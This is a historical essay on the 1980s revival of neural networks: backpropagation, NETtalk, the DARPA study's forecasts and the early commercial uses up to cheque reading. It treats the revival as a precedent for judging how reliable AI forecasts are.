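# The 1980s neural network revival as a precedent for AI forecasts: right method, wrong timing

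## Backpropagation and the 1986 revival of neural networks

A neural network is a program made of layers of simple units whose connection strengths come from training on examples. Researchers have worked on such programs since the 1940s. Most of those in the United States gave up the approach around 1969, and a new group revived it in the 1980s. The revival is usually associated with 1986, when the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland published two volumes titled *Parallel Distributed Processing*. That year Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams also published a four-page paper in *Nature* on a training procedure called backpropagation.

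Backpropagation works out, layer by layer from the output back, how much each connection contributed to a neural network's error. It took over much of AI, but only after about 2010. People who backed neural networks in 1986 were therefore right about the method, though those who expected large results within a few years were wrong about the timing. Current AI systems come from the same family of methods, so the episode is a natural precedent for forecasting AI now. To use it, forecasters need to find out what the long delay consisted of and whether anyone could have estimated it beforehand.

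### Units, weights and layers

A unit receives numbers from other units, multiplies each by the weight of its connection, adds up the products, and passes the sum through a fixed function to produce its output. A weight is the adjustable strength of a connection. It can be negative, in which case activity in the sending unit lowers the receiving unit's sum. Most networks also give each unit a bias, an adjustable number added to the sum that shifts the point at which the unit switches on.

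The units are arranged in layers. The input layer holds the data, for instance the letters of a word, and the output layer holds the answer. Any layers in between are hidden layers. Training is difficult because the examples specify what the input and output units should do, but not what the hidden units should do.

The fixed function in most networks of the 1980s was the sigmoid, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x). Its S-shaped curve runs from nearly 0 for large negative sums, through ½ at zero, to nearly 1 for large positive sums. Because the curve is smooth, a small change in a weight produces a small change in the output. The slope is also convenient to compute, since it equals y(1 − y) when the unit's output is y.

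Training is the search for weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples. The programmer supplies inputs paired with correct outputs, measures how far the network's outputs are from the correct ones, and changes the weights slightly to reduce that error. The measurement and adjustment are repeated hundreds or thousands of times.

### Why single-layer networks fell from favour

The best-known early network was the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt built in 1958. Training changed only one layer of its weights. Rosenblatt had a rule for adjusting these weights and a proof that the rule would find suitable ones whenever they existed. He also claimed that one could build conscious brains able to reproduce themselves on an assembly line, according to Popular Science's *A forecast on artificial intelligence, from the 1980s and beyond*, which reprints a 1989 article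 on the revival by Naomi Freundlich.

For many simple tasks, no suitable weights exist. One example is "exclusive or", where the unit should switch on if exactly one of two inputs is on. The unit switches on when aA + bB exceeds a threshold t, where A and B are each either 0 or 1. It has to stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It has to switch on for A alone and for B alone, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b exceeds 2t, which is at least t, so the unit wrongly switches on when both inputs are on. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, leading figures of the rival school that wrote intelligence down as explicit rules, published *Perceptrons*, a book of proofs about limits of this general kind.

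Specialists knew in 1969 that a network with a hidden layer could solve the exclusive-or problem, but they had no good way to train one. Tom Schwartz, a consultant whom Freundlich interviewed, attributed the decline of neural networks to the lack of a training method. Freundlich also cited the disappointment that followed Rosenblatt's promises. Funding and researchers moved to rule-based AI.

This familiar story gives too little attention to work outside the English-speaking world. Schmidhuber (2022) points out in *Annotated History of Modern AI and Deep Learning* that Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa were training networks with several layers in Ukraine by 1965, one layer at a time, and that Shun-Ichi Amari in Japan proposed training all the layers together in 1967. Schmidhuber acknowledges that he is involved in a long dispute over credit in this field, so his judgments of other researchers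 call for some caution. Still, the dates are evidence that hidden layers could be trained before the 1980s. The English-speaking field lacked a widely known method that was both general and efficient.

### How backpropagation works

The procedure begins with a measure of error. If y is the actual output of a unit and d the desired one, the total error is

E = ½ Σ (y − d)²

where the sum runs over all output units and all examples. The aim is to make E small. For this one needs the gradient of each weight, the rate at which the error changes when that weight changes slightly, written ∂E/∂w. If the gradient is positive, lowering the weight reduces the error; if it is negative, raising the weight does. Gradient descent changes every weight by a small step in the helpful direction:

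Δw = −ε · ∂E/∂w

where ε, the learning rate, sets the size of the step.

Calculating the gradient for a weight deep inside the network requires the chain rule of calculus, which multiplies the rates of change along a chain of effects. If one turn of a knob raises the pressure by two units, and each unit of pressure raises the temperature by three degrees, one turn raises the temperature by six degrees. Similarly, a weight affects the sum entering one unit, which affects that unit's output, which affects the units above, and so on up to the error. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, organised the calculation as follows, where w_ji is the weight from unit i to unit j.

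1. Run the network forward. For each unit compute the sum x_j = Σ y_i w_ji and the output y_j = σ(x_j), one layer after another, and keep all the outputs.
2. At each output unit, find how the error depends on the output: ∂E/∂y_j = y_j − d_j.
3. Carry this back through the sigmoid by multiplying by its slope: ∂E/∂x_j = ∂E/∂y_j · y_j(1 − y_j).
4. Get the gradient of each weight leading into the unit: ∂E/∂w_ji = ∂E/∂x_j · y_i.
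5. Get the corresponding figure for each unit i in the layer below, by adding up its effects on everything it feeds: ∂E/∂y_i = Σ_j ∂E/∂x_j · w_ji.
6. Treat that layer as the layer above was treated, from step 3 on, until the input is reached. Then change all the weights.

The perceptron's rule had no equivalent of step 5, which calculates a separate error for each hidden unit even though the examples include no target outputs for those units.

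Backpropagation also takes far less computation than the obvious way to find a gradient, which is to nudge one weight, run the whole network again and measure the change in error. For n weights, that method takes n + 1 runs. *Who Invented the Reverse Mode of Differentiation?* (Griewank, 2012) explains that the backward calculation yields all n derivatives for a small multiple of the computation in one forward run, however large n is. For a network of 18,629 weights, nudging would take 18,630 runs for each example, while backpropagation takes the equivalent of only a few. This saving makes it practical to train large networks by gradient descent. Backpropagation does need more memory, because the backward pass uses every intermediate output of the forward pass.

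### A worked example

The smallest network with a hidden layer has one input, one hidden unit and one output unit in a row. In this example, the input and target are both 1, both weights are 0.5, there are no biases, and the hidden and output units use the sigmoid.

In the forward pass, the hidden unit's sum is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, and its output is σ(0.5) = 0.622. The output unit's sum is 0.5 × 0.622 = 0.311, and its output is σ(0.311) = 0.577. The target is 1, so the error is ½(0.577 − 1)² = 0.0894.

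Going backward:

- At the output, ∂E/∂y = 0.577 − 1 = −0.423.
- The slope of the sigmoid there is 0.577 × 0.423 = 0.244, so ∂E/∂x = −0.423 × 0.244 = −0.103.
- The second weight, from hidden unit to output, carries the value 0.622, so its gradient is −0.103 × 0.622 = **−0.0642**.
- The hidden unit's own figure is −0.103 × 0.5 = −0.0516.
- The slope at the hidden unit is 0.622 × 0.378 = 0.235, which gives −0.0516 × 0.235 = −0.0121.
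- The first weight carries the input, 1, so its gradient is **−0.0121**.

Both gradients are negative, so both weights should go up. With a learning rate of 1, the weights become 0.512 and 0.564, the output rises from 0.577 to 0.587, and the error falls from 0.0894 to 0.0852. Many such steps would bring the output close to 1.

The first weight's gradient is 0.19 times the second's. To reach the first weight, backpropagation multiplied the error by a weight of 0.5 and a sigmoid slope of 0.235, and that slope can never exceed 0.25. This shrinking is harmless with one hidden layer, but with many layers such factors multiply together, which later became a main reason deep networks were hard to train.

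### What the 1986 paper showed

Rumelhart and colleagues derived the procedure in about a page and spent much of the rest of the paper on what the hidden units had learned. One network had six inputs, each on or off, and had to report whether the pattern was symmetrical about its middle. No single input gives any evidence about symmetry, so the network needed a hidden layer, and two hidden units were enough. After 1,425 passes through the 64 possible patterns, each hidden unit had learned weights of equal size and opposite sign on either side of the middle, in the ratio 1:2:4. The weighted inputs from a symmetrical pattern therefore cancel to zero. Any other pattern leaves a remainder, because the ratio gives each arrangement of three inputs a different sum. The remainder switches on one of the hidden units, which suppresses the output.

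Their other example used two family trees of identical shape, one English and one Italian, with 24 people between them. The network received a person and a relationship, such as Colin and "has aunt", and had to produce the right relative. Each person had a separate input unit, so the input did not indicate anyone's nationality or generation. After 1,500 passes through 100 of the 104 facts, one unit in the first hidden layer distinguished English people from Italian, another encoded a person's generation, and another encoded the branch of the family. The network also correctly completed the four facts left out of training. Four test cases are very few, but with 24 possible answers to each, luck is an unlikely explanation.

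Backpropagation could learn representations, whereas the perceptron's designer had to fix its feature detectors by hand. *Deep learning applied to computational mechanics* (2022) quotes an interview in which Hinton said this ability was what interested psychologists, and eventually AI researchers.

Rumelhart and colleagues acknowledged two weaknesses. The first was that gradient descent can stop in a local minimum, a set of weights that no small change improves even though better sets exist. They reported that this very rarely mattered in practice, and that adding a few connections usually solved the problem when it did. The second was that the procedure in its current form was not a plausible model of learning in brains. Their evidence on local minima came from networks that would now count as tiny. The symmetry network, for example, had 17 adjustable numbers, including biases. A reader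 in 1986 had no strong reason to assume that the evidence would carry over to networks a thousand or a million times larger, and the paper gives no forecast of when such networks would exist.

### Who had it earlier

The mathematics of backpropagation was at least sixteen years old by 1986. Seppo Linnainmaa, a student at Helsinki, set it out in his 1970 master's thesis as a way to track how rounding errors build up in a long calculation. According to Griewank, Linnainmaa published some of the results in English only in 1976 and did not advertise them as an efficient way to compute gradients, so there was little response until the late 1980s. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014), an earlier survey by Schmidhuber, acknowledges that the thesis does not mention neural networks.

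Paul Werbos did have neural networks in mind. He discussed the idea in his 1974 doctoral thesis and described its application to neural networks in work from 1981 and 1982. According to an online history, *backstory of backpropagation*, he had worked out the method by 1971 and spent the next decade failing to get it published. The same history describes Linnainmaa as having "priority but no paternity", which seems about right. *Automatic differentiation in machine learning* (2015) traces related calculations to control theory around 1960. David Parker and Yann Le Cun each found variants for neural networks around 1985. The 1986 paper credits Parker and Le Cun, but not Linnainmaa or Werbos.

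The dates matter more to the question of timing than the dispute over credit. The delay was forty years if measured from 1970, or about twenty-five if measured from 1986. Between those two dates, almost nobody used the algorithm on neural networks, partly because it was obscure. Expensive hardware may also have delayed the revival itself. Schmidhuber estimates that computing became about 1,000 times cheaper between 1970 and 1985, so researchers in the mid-1980s could run experiments that would have been very costly for Linnainmaa.

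### The Parallel Distributed Processing volumes

The *Nature* paper was a short version of a 45-page chapter in the first of the two *Parallel Distributed Processing* (PDP) volumes. In the chapter, the three authors called Minsky and Papert's pessimism about learning in multilayer machines misplaced. The volumes as a whole, subtitled *Explorations in the Microstructure of Cognition*, were primarily a work of psychology.

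Most cognitive scientists of the time thought the mind worked something like a computer program, applying rules to symbols one step after another. *Parallel Distributed Processing* proposed that a thought or a memory is a pattern of activity spread over many units, that knowledge lies in the weights between them, and that learning is the gradual change of those weights. On this view, a mind can behave as though it followed a rule without storing the rule anywhere. In the book's most disputed case, Rumelhart and McClelland trained a network on English verbs and their past forms, and the same set of weights came to handle both regular verbs such as "walk" and exceptions such as "go". The research programme that explains or builds intelligence in this way is called connectionism.

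*Philosophy of Cognitive Science in the Age of Deep Learning* (Millière, 2024) reviews the main objection to connectionism, which Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn pressed in 1988. They argued that human thought is systematic, so anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. A system of symbols and rules has this property automatically because it builds both thoughts from the same parts. If a connectionist network lacks such parts, they said, it is a poor model of the mind, and if it has them, it is only a symbol system built from other material. Connectionists answered that people are less systematic than the objection assumes, and that networks can have structured representations of another kind.

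The objection was to connectionism as a theory of the human mind. Even if it was entirely sound, networks could still turn out to be the best way to build machines that recognise speech or translate text, and a forecaster needs only that claim about machines. Conversely, a faithful model of the mind might be useless to an engineer. In the late 1980s people usually made the claims about minds and machines together, and some of the excitement over machines rested on the claim about brains, even though the 1986 paper says its training procedure is not a plausible model of how brains learn.

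### NETtalk

NETtalk, a program that read English aloud, made backpropagation widely known. Terrence Sejnowski, a biophysicist at Johns Hopkins University, and Charles Rosenberg of Princeton built it. English spelling was a good test problem because it mixes rules with exceptions. The "a" is long in "gave" and "brave" but not in "have". Commercial systems such as DECtalk handled this with hand-written rules and a large table of irregular words.

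*Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text* (Sejnowski and Rosenberg, 1987) describes the design. The network takes seven letters at a time and must identify the phoneme, or elementary speech sound, for the middle letter, using the other six as context. Each of the seven positions has 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, for a total of 203. These feed 80 hidden units, which feed 26 output units that represent features of speech such as voicing, tongue position and stress. The network has 18,629 weights. The window was narrow partly because computing power was limited, and a seven-letter network took a few days to train.

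Their first training text was a transcript of 1,024 words of informal speech by a first-grader. After 50 passes through the text, the network gave the correct phoneme 95% of the time. On the next 439 words from the same child, which were not used in training, it scored 78%. These scores are for single sounds, so they overstate how well the network read whole words. If errors were independent, a network that got 78% of sounds right would pronounce a five-letter word perfectly less than 30% of the time. However, many of the errors were mild, such as using the "th" of "thesis" in place of the "th" of "these", and listeners could follow the speech.

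A larger test used a dictionary of 20,012 words. A version with 120 hidden units, trained on the 1,000 most common words, reached 98% on those words and 77% on the whole dictionary without further training. Five training passes through the full dictionary raised the latter score to 90%. A network with no hidden units, in effect the kind of machine that had fallen from favour after 1969, reached 82% on the 1,000 common words. A single layer could therefore achieve most of the accuracy on the training words, and the hidden layer that backpropagation made trainable raised it from 82% to 98%. That was a real gain on a set of words full of exceptions, but smaller than an audience hearing the finished product would have guessed.

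Another of the paper's results has aged well. With both axes logarithmic, the error rate plotted against the number of training words fell roughly on a straight line. The paper likened this to human practice, which follows a similar curve. The plot also showed how performance varied with the amount of training, though only for one small task. A relation of this kind is useful for estimating how much more training a better result requires.

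NETtalk was better known for the sound of its training than for its error rates. Sejnowski played a tape recording of the training at his lectures, and Freundlich's article in Popular Science opens with one of these lectures, in a crowded hall at Columbia University. The tape began with bursts of noise in a childlike voice, which turned into babble and then, after many repetitions, into words. Sejnowski told the audience that a computer had taught itself to pronounce English overnight, and they broke into applause. The babble was a result of the training, because the network had early on learned to tell vowels from consonants but still produced one vowel for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants. The voice, however, came from a speech synthesiser, which in Sejnowski and Rosenberg's experiments was DECtalk with its own letter-to-sound stage switched off. Some of what made the tape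 sound like a child learning to talk was therefore conventional engineering.

The magazine also reported that NETtalk, after training on 1,000 words, developed a 20,000-word dictionary within a week. The magazine did not mention that the network still got about one sound in ten wrong after five passes through that dictionary. Sejnowski and Rosenberg had cautioned that the network was too simple to be a good model of how people learn to read, and that they had not aimed for perfect performance.

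### Method claims and date claims

Someone who left that lecture hall impressed by NETtalk could have drawn either of two conclusions. One was that networks trained by backpropagation would eventually recognise speech, read handwriting and do much else that rule-based programs did badly. The other was that they would do so within, say, five years. The first is a method claim, that an approach will eventually produce a capability, and the second is a date claim, that the capability will arrive by a stated time. NETtalk was decent evidence for the method claim, because a single general procedure, given no rules of English, had learned much of English pronunciation and could apply it to new words. It was hardly evidence for the date claim, because a date also depends on how much larger the networks, training texts and computers would have to be, and on how fast they would grow. People still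 made date claims, including a 1988 study for DARPA, the US military's research agency, which predicted that electronic networks would approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system within five years.

The claim about the method has since proved correct for a wide range of tasks. Engineers still train AI systems by backpropagation, and Schmidhuber notes that it is the foundation of PyTorch and TensorFlow, the software packages used to build most neural networks. Millière goes further and describes modern deep networks as fulfilling the connectionist programme, now that a lack of computing resources no longer holds it back.

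## What was predicted for neural networks between 1986 and 1992

The DARPA study that produced the comparison with a bee gave numbers and dates for its predictions. It followed a conference on neural networks in San Diego in the summer of 1987, which about 2,000 people attended. Jasper Lupo, a DARPA manager, asked researchers for position papers, received almost 300, and commissioned a national study. It ran from October 1987 to February 1988, and the full technical report is MIT Lincoln Laboratory's *DARPA Neural Network Study* (1989).

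The director was Bernard Widrow, a Stanford engineer who had built an early network called Adaline. His panels heard about 250 presentations in five months. Many of the people involved had a stake in the answer. Rumelhart sat on the panel that drew up a research programme, several panellists worked for companies developing neural network products, and one of Widrow's advisers, the Nobel prize-winning physicist Leon Cooper, had founded such a company, Nestor. But Widrow complained in his overview about hype and extravagant claims. The panels also kept returning to three questions from the physicist Richard Feynman: what neural networks were good for, how anyone knew, and how well other methods did the same job.

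### A chart of animals and machines

The members compared brains and computers by storage, the number of connections (or interconnects) a system could hold, and speed, the number it could process each second. Simulating a connection takes one multiply-and-add, so a network with 20,000 connections needs about 20,000 of these operations to process one input.

They assumed that the human cerebral cortex has 10^11 neurons with roughly 1,000 connections each, or 10^14 connections in total. At about 100 signals a second per connection, its speed is 10^16 interconnects per second. They estimated the speed of a fly's brain at 10^9 and that of the computers then available for simulating networks at roughly 10^7. The table gives some of the individual figures from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, along with the hardware the members expected five or six years later.

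| System | Interconnects stored | Interconnects per second |
|---|---|---|
| IBM PC/AT personal computer | 100,000 | 25,000 |
| Sun 3 workstation | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| Connection Machine CM-2, a parallel computer | 64 million | 13 million |
| Cray X-MP supercomputer | 2 million | 50 million |
| MX-1/16, an experimental machine (projected) | 50 million | 120 million |
| Fly | – | 10^9 |
| Hardware expected in five or six years | 10^10 | 10^12 |
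| Human | 10^14 | 10^16 |

A Cray supercomputer was therefore about twenty times slower than a fly. The members also found that it offered little more for this kind of work than systems costing far less.

The chart covers only capacity. A computer as fast as a fly's nervous system would still need a network design, a training procedure and suitable examples before it could do anything that a fly does. The members were aware of this, and wrote that too little was known about how long it would take to train networks large enough for real problems. They added that training could take as much effort as conventional programming if it proved slow and needed human supervision. The mathematical theory of training covered networks with modest numbers of units, while researchers wanted to build networks with millions. Nobody in the study estimated when these questions would be answered.

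### The hardware projection

The expected hardware, most of which did not yet exist, was about 100,000 times faster than the simulators of 1988. The members listed special chips using charge-coupled devices (about three years away), chips made of gallium arsenide instead of silicon (within five years), and chips that mixed analog and digital circuits. They thought single chips could approach 10^12 interconnects per second within a few years, and that engineers could link a thousand or more of them to gain storage. On their timeline, optical devices had the highest speed and storage, but they called optics the least mature of the technologies and considered optical storage still a little uncertain.

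The members looked five or six years ahead because DARPA had asked for a programme plan covering the next five years. They surveyed what engineers might deliver in that period rather than choosing a capability, such as recognising continuous speech, and estimating when the hardware for it would arrive.

The panels also disagreed about where the hardware would come from. The panel on advanced hardware expected that neural networks would have to rely on new technologies in the long run. The panel on simulation thought the necessary components already existed in the digital signal processors that manufacturers were making for radar and communications, so neural networks would get a "free ride" on that industry's progress. This panel also rejected the popular argument that machines should have thousands of slow processors because brains work this way, since connections are harder to provide in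 electronics than in a brain. The disagreement affects the date, because a field that needs its own chips has to wait for someone to pay for them, while one that can use other people's chips moves at the speed of the wider industry.

The study concluded that research would not face major hardware bottlenecks over the next five years or so, provided someone pursued "a balanced technology development program". It also concluded that hardware was already holding back important applications, and that without better machines the field would "once again drift off into the wilderness", a reference to the lean years between 1960 and 1980. Together these conclusions form a coherent forecast that hardware would be adequate if DARPA paid for it and inadequate if not, but this is closer to a funding proposal than to a prediction of what would happen.

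The members' evidence for a hardware shortage was mixed. When they plotted the applications they had reviewed on the same chart as the animals, every application fell in a small patch in the bottom corner, well within the reach of existing simulators. They said this was because researchers without funding had used cheap personal computers and chosen problems those computers could handle. That is plausible, but it also means that in 1988 nobody had shown a valuable application that worked in principle and lacked only a faster computer.

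### Four applications in use

Researchers described 77 applications to the study, and MIT Lincoln Laboratory found that four of them were in actual use:

- a system from Nestor that judged the risk of loan applications;
- a monitor that GTE was installing on a production line for fluorescent bulbs;
- a speech recogniser from Intel with a vocabulary of 100 words;
- an adaptive channel equaliser, which stabilised voice signals on long-distance telephone lines.

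Backpropagation, the method that had caused the excitement of 1986, had so far contributed little to the products. None of the descriptions mentions it. Nestor used a different training method, the bulb monitor had a single layer, and the equaliser, which the members thought was perhaps the most commercially successful neural network to date, had one neuron.

Backpropagation did better in demonstrations. Sejnowski's group trained a network on 104 sonar echoes to tell a metal cylinder from a rock on the sea floor, and it classified 90% of another 104 correctly. Richard Lippmann of Lincoln Laboratory trained one to identify ten vowels spoken by 67 men, women and children, and its error rate equalled that of the best conventional classifier. Matching specialised programs was impressive for a general method without hand-written rules. But customers who already owned a conventional classifier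 had no strong reason to replace it, so these results did not support a forecast of rapid adoption.

The members expected neural networks to find a niche beside databases and rule-based systems, and thought the networks were highly unlikely to replace either. They gave no date for this forecast. Given what happened after 2010, it was too cautious about the method, even though the same people expected a hundred-thousandfold gain in speed within six years.

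### The bee in the press

Newspapers and magazines reduced the hardware projection to one claim, that neural networks would match a bee's complexity within five years. According to Popular Science, such networks would be enough for battlefield surveillance and detecting stealth aircraft. Craig Fields, DARPA's deputy director of research, defended the bee as a goal: "Bees are pretty smart compared with smart weapons." He said bees could take evasive action and choose their routes and targets.

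The overview in the technical report sets no date for matching a bee. It includes the bee on its chart, uses it as an example of capacity well beyond the hardware of the time, and projects a large increase in capacity. The reporters' version presumably came from this. The claim changed as other writers repeated it. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *low iq computing* presented it as a limitation, saying that in five years the networks would "only approach" a bee's complexity. *Military Funding*, a student page at Swarthmore College, later said DARPA hoped for a system with a bee's *intelligence*.

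Complexity is very different from intelligence. An engineer can check a claim about complexity by counting connections, but a machine with a bee's intelligence would have to navigate several kilometres, recognise flowers and land on them. Nobody in the study had estimated what training that would take. In his remark about evading and choosing routes, Fields assumed that the hardware would be enough to produce the behaviour.

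### The money

The study led to a recommendation that DARPA spend about $400 million on neural networks over eight years. The figure is given as more than $400 million in Pennisi's *Neural Nets Are Sparking Heated Debates Among Their Enthusiasts* and as $390 million on the Swarthmore page. In November 1988 the Pentagon announced $33 million over 17 months, or about $23 million a year, compared with the $50 million a year implied by the recommendation. Officials would look at the results before deciding whether to spend more, according to the Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988).

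DARPA had not yet accepted the case for neural networks. The Scientist's *Funding Briefs* described its plan as a programme of "seed grants", intended partly to establish whether a long-term investment would be wise. Much of the money would go to comparing neural networks with Bayesian classifiers, an established statistical method for sorting data into categories, on speed, accuracy and cost. The first applications were to be sonar, continuous speech and military target recognition.

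The smaller budget makes the hardware projection difficult to score. If the hardware of 1994 fell short, the members may have been wrong about the technology, or they may have been right about it but not received the programme that their forecast assumed. Anyone using the forecast for planning in 1988 would have had to predict DARPA's budget as well. The study's one forecast with a probability is about funding. ESPRIT II, a European research programme, expected about $15 million for neural networks in the spring of 1988 "with about 70% probability", and planned a second phase of about $45 million.

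### Commercial forecasts

In September 1988, the Los Angeles Times article *The Day of Brain-Like Computers Is Dawning* reported a forecast by Tom Schwartz, the consultant who had blamed the field's decline on the lack of a training method. He expected the market for modelling tools, the software customers use to build their own networks, to grow by 50% a year for five years and reach $150 million by 1992. These figures imply a starting market of about $20 million a year.

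Growth of 50% a year was modest compared with what Schwartz had just seen. By his count, users had fewer than 12 copies of such software in June 1987 and almost 10,000 by July 1988. Buying a modelling tool shows that someone wants to try the technology, but it is much weaker evidence that the technology is useful to them. Only four applications were in use at the time, so most buyers were probably experimenting. Such sales can rise quickly and then collapse once the experiments disappoint, even if the method is sound.

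Consultants and analysts told the newspaper that about 250 companies worldwide had significant neural network projects, and that the United States had 35 to 40 start-ups in the field. Only two, Nestor and Excalibur Technologies, were publicly traded. Gerald Michalski, an analyst at the research firm NewScience Associates, said that neural networks were a technology and not yet an industry.

Widrow told the same newspaper that some useful applications would come in the next decade, but that building a whole brain "might take a thousand years". The article also reported that scientists in the field were convinced neural networks would dramatically change computing within two decades, that is, by 2008. That forecast sets a date, but a reader in 2008 would still have to decide what counts as dramatic.

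Much of the other enthusiasm had no date. Cooper compared neural networks in importance to the telephone or the transistor. Lupo wrote in his foreword to the DARPA study that they would provide the next major advance in computing. A Los Angeles Times feature (1987) described scientists working on the first machines that would help to colonise space stations and distant planets. Joel Davis, who managed research for the US Navy, recalled in *Introduction* (Davis, 1995) that ten years earlier he had predicted biologically motivated networks "shortly". Although predictions without dates cannot be late, they can still mislead investors or students, who will tend to assume a date, probably an early one.

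### What the sceptics predicted

Critics in 1988 were no more specific about dates than most enthusiasts. Minsky and Papert reissued *Perceptrons* that year with an epilogue on the new networks. Their main concern was scaling, and they argued that success on a small problem gives little assurance about a large one, because the training time and the precision of the weights may have to grow much faster than the problem. They expected intelligence to come from many small, specialised networks connected in particular ways, and doubted that one large uniform network would produce it.

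The symmetry network in the 1986 paper, whose weights doubled from one input to the next, illustrates the problem. With 20 inputs on either side of the middle instead of three, the largest weight would have to be about 524,000 times the smallest, and the weights would have to be accurate enough for symmetrical patterns to cancel out. A reader could easily conclude that such solutions were curiosities, but Sejnowski and Rosenberg had already trained a network with roughly a thousand times as many weights on the much messier problem of English spelling.

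Minsky had also presented his doubts to the DARPA study, in an October 1987 talk titled "Progress in Neural Networks?". Another speaker, Yaser Abu-Mostafa of Caltech, expressed the scaling concern mathematically. According to the summary of his talk in the MIT Lincoln Laboratory report, finding weights for an arbitrary mapping from inputs to outputs is NP-complete, which means that every known method can take impractically long as the problem grows. He concluded that designers would have to build prior knowledge about each task into the network as "hints".

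A result of this type concerns the worst case among all possible mappings. Speech and images are far from arbitrary, so training might be manageable for the tasks people care about even if it is hopeless for others. In 1987 nobody could say which tasks would be manageable. The theorem was therefore a good reason to distrust short deadlines, but not to think that large networks would never work.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's systematicity objection of 1988 had no date attached, and it concerned theories of the human mind more than machines.

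Thomas Knight, a computer scientist at MIT, raised a more practical objection in *Computers you can train work somewhat like a brain* (The Christian Science Monitor, November 1988). If the government changed the tax rules on home loans, he said, the owner of a rule-based system could find the relevant rule and edit it, but a trained network has no single place where it calculates what a borrower can afford. Knight nevertheless called the neural network approach almost irresistible. His point suggests that banks and other businesses whose rules change often would adopt networks slowly, and it would apply to large networks as much as to small ones.

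The sceptics were therefore right to ask about scaling, and a forecaster who had listened to them would have set later dates. But the sceptics had no way to say how much later. If the obstacle was training time, for example, the delay depended on how quickly computers improved and whether anyone found a better training procedure, and neither the epilogue nor Abu-Mostafa's result provided an estimate of either.

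### Did anyone forecast human-level AI?

The table lists the few claims above that give a date, plus one from The Christian Science Monitor. Where people gave a number of years, the dates are calculated from 1988.

| Claim | Who made it | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Sales of modelling tools reach $150 million | Tom Schwartz | 1992 |
| Networks approach the complexity of a bee's nervous system | DARPA, as the press reported it | about 1993 |
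| Hardware stores 10^10 interconnects and processes 10^12 a second | Members of the DARPA study | 1993–94 |
| Some useful applications | Bernard Widrow | 1998 |
| Computing changes dramatically | Scientists in the field | 2008 |
| A machine that can think | Unnamed researchers | 2008–2038, or never |

Only the last claim is about anything like human-level AI. The newspaper did not name the researchers or explain what they meant by thinking. The researchers said it might never happen, and the period they gave has not yet ended. Neither The Christian Science Monitor nor Widrow, who had led the most prominent study of the subject, gave reason to expect human-level AI by the mid-1990s.

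A broader search gives a similar picture. Luke Muehlhauser, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy Project, read several histories of AI and tracked down the original sources of many published predictions. He wanted to test the common view that AI has a long record of hype and that current forecasts are therefore probably too optimistic as well. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?* (Muehlhauser, 2016) places the peak of hype between 1956 and 1973, when some leading researchers expected human-level AI within a few decades. After about 1973, few experts seemed to discuss it as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier predictions had failed so visibly.

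The collection of forecasts that Muehlhauser examined has only three from 1971 to 1992, two by the roboticist Hans Moravec and one by the computer scientist David Waltz. Both made their forecasts by extending trends in computing power to the point where machines would match an estimate of the brain's. Waltz worked at Thinking Machines, which made the Connection Machine, and sat on one of the DARPA study's panels, so at least one person close to the neural network revival published a date. He based it on hardware trends, not on the progress of backpropagation or the performance of systems like NETtalk.

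This evidence has several weaknesses. Muehlhauser points out that the collection of 65 forecasts is small and probably biased towards people the searchers already knew about, and that searchers from machine learning might have found different ones. He came across more forecasts in his own reading. His discussion of the 1980s is mostly about expert systems, the rule-based programs that companies were buying in large numbers, and does not treat the neural network revival separately. He found no survey of experts between 1972 and 2005. In the 1972 survey, 27% of 67 British and American computer scientists expected machines with adult human intelligence within 20 years, but most of them were presumably not thinking of neural networks, which were then out of favour.

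Published predictions also may not match what researchers believed. Those who remembered the failed promises of the 1960s had good reason to keep an optimistic date to themselves. In 1984 a panel of senior AI researchers warned colleagues that inflated expectations could end in an "AI winter", a collapse of interest and funding. A researcher might well have expected human-level AI by 2000, said so in private, and published only that neural networks were promising, but nobody can now count how many did.

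Even with these reservations, the revival is a poor example of a failed forecast of human-level AI. Only three such forecasts are known from two decades, all based on hardware trends, and they don't amount to a consensus that events could refute. People who remember experts in the 1980s promising thinking machines within a few years are mostly remembering the 1960s. Nearly all the revival's promises that came with dates were about chips, sales and specialised applications.

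## What slowed and what kept working from 1990 to 2012

Many specialised applications of neural networks arrived roughly when the method's more careful backers had expected. Banks and factories were using neural networks in the 1990s, though progress stalled in some areas, including the recognition of everyday objects in photographs. This record fits badly with the common account that the method stalled for two decades and then suddenly worked in 2012. The field lost its standing later, and for a shorter time, than that account implies.

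### Reading cheques

Yann LeCun, who had found a variant of backpropagation around 1985, joined Bell Labs in October 1988. In an interview with Mitchell on *Machine Learning*, a podcast on the history of the field, he recalled that his new colleagues gave him a large computer and about 7,000 handwritten digits from ZIP codes, which seemed like a huge collection at the time. Within two months, his network had beaten everyone else's results on those digits.

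His network was convolutional. In an ordinary network, each hidden unit has its own weight for every pixel, so learning to detect a stroke in one corner of the image doesn't help it detect the same stroke in another. In a convolutional network, a hidden unit receives only a small patch, say 5 by 5 pixels, and copies of it with the same 25 weights cover the other patches. The network can therefore detect the same stroke anywhere in the image, and it has far fewer weights to learn from the examples. Backpropagation still trains the network, and the gradient of a shared weight is the sum of the gradients from all its copies.

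The digit recogniser took about seven years to get from the laboratory to banks. After field trials, NCR built it into its commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996, according to *Between the Booms*, a history of AI after the 1980s boom in Communications of the ACM. In 1997, *Reading Checks with Multilayer Graph Transformer Networks*, by Le Cun, Bottou and Bengio, reported that the system was reading millions of cheques a month. A year later the figure was several million a day, according to *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition*, by LeCun, Bottou and colleagues (1998). At one point it read more than 10% of all cheques deposited in the United States, according to the journalist Cade Metz, quoted in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*.

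A network LeCun described in 1998 had seven layers and 60,000 weights, about three times as many weights as NETtalk. The cheque reader combined networks of this kind with statistical models that interpreted the whole document, and its designers trained the parts together. The reader was a large commercial success for backpropagation, on a task where each character had ten possible answers.

### Steering a van and playing backgammon

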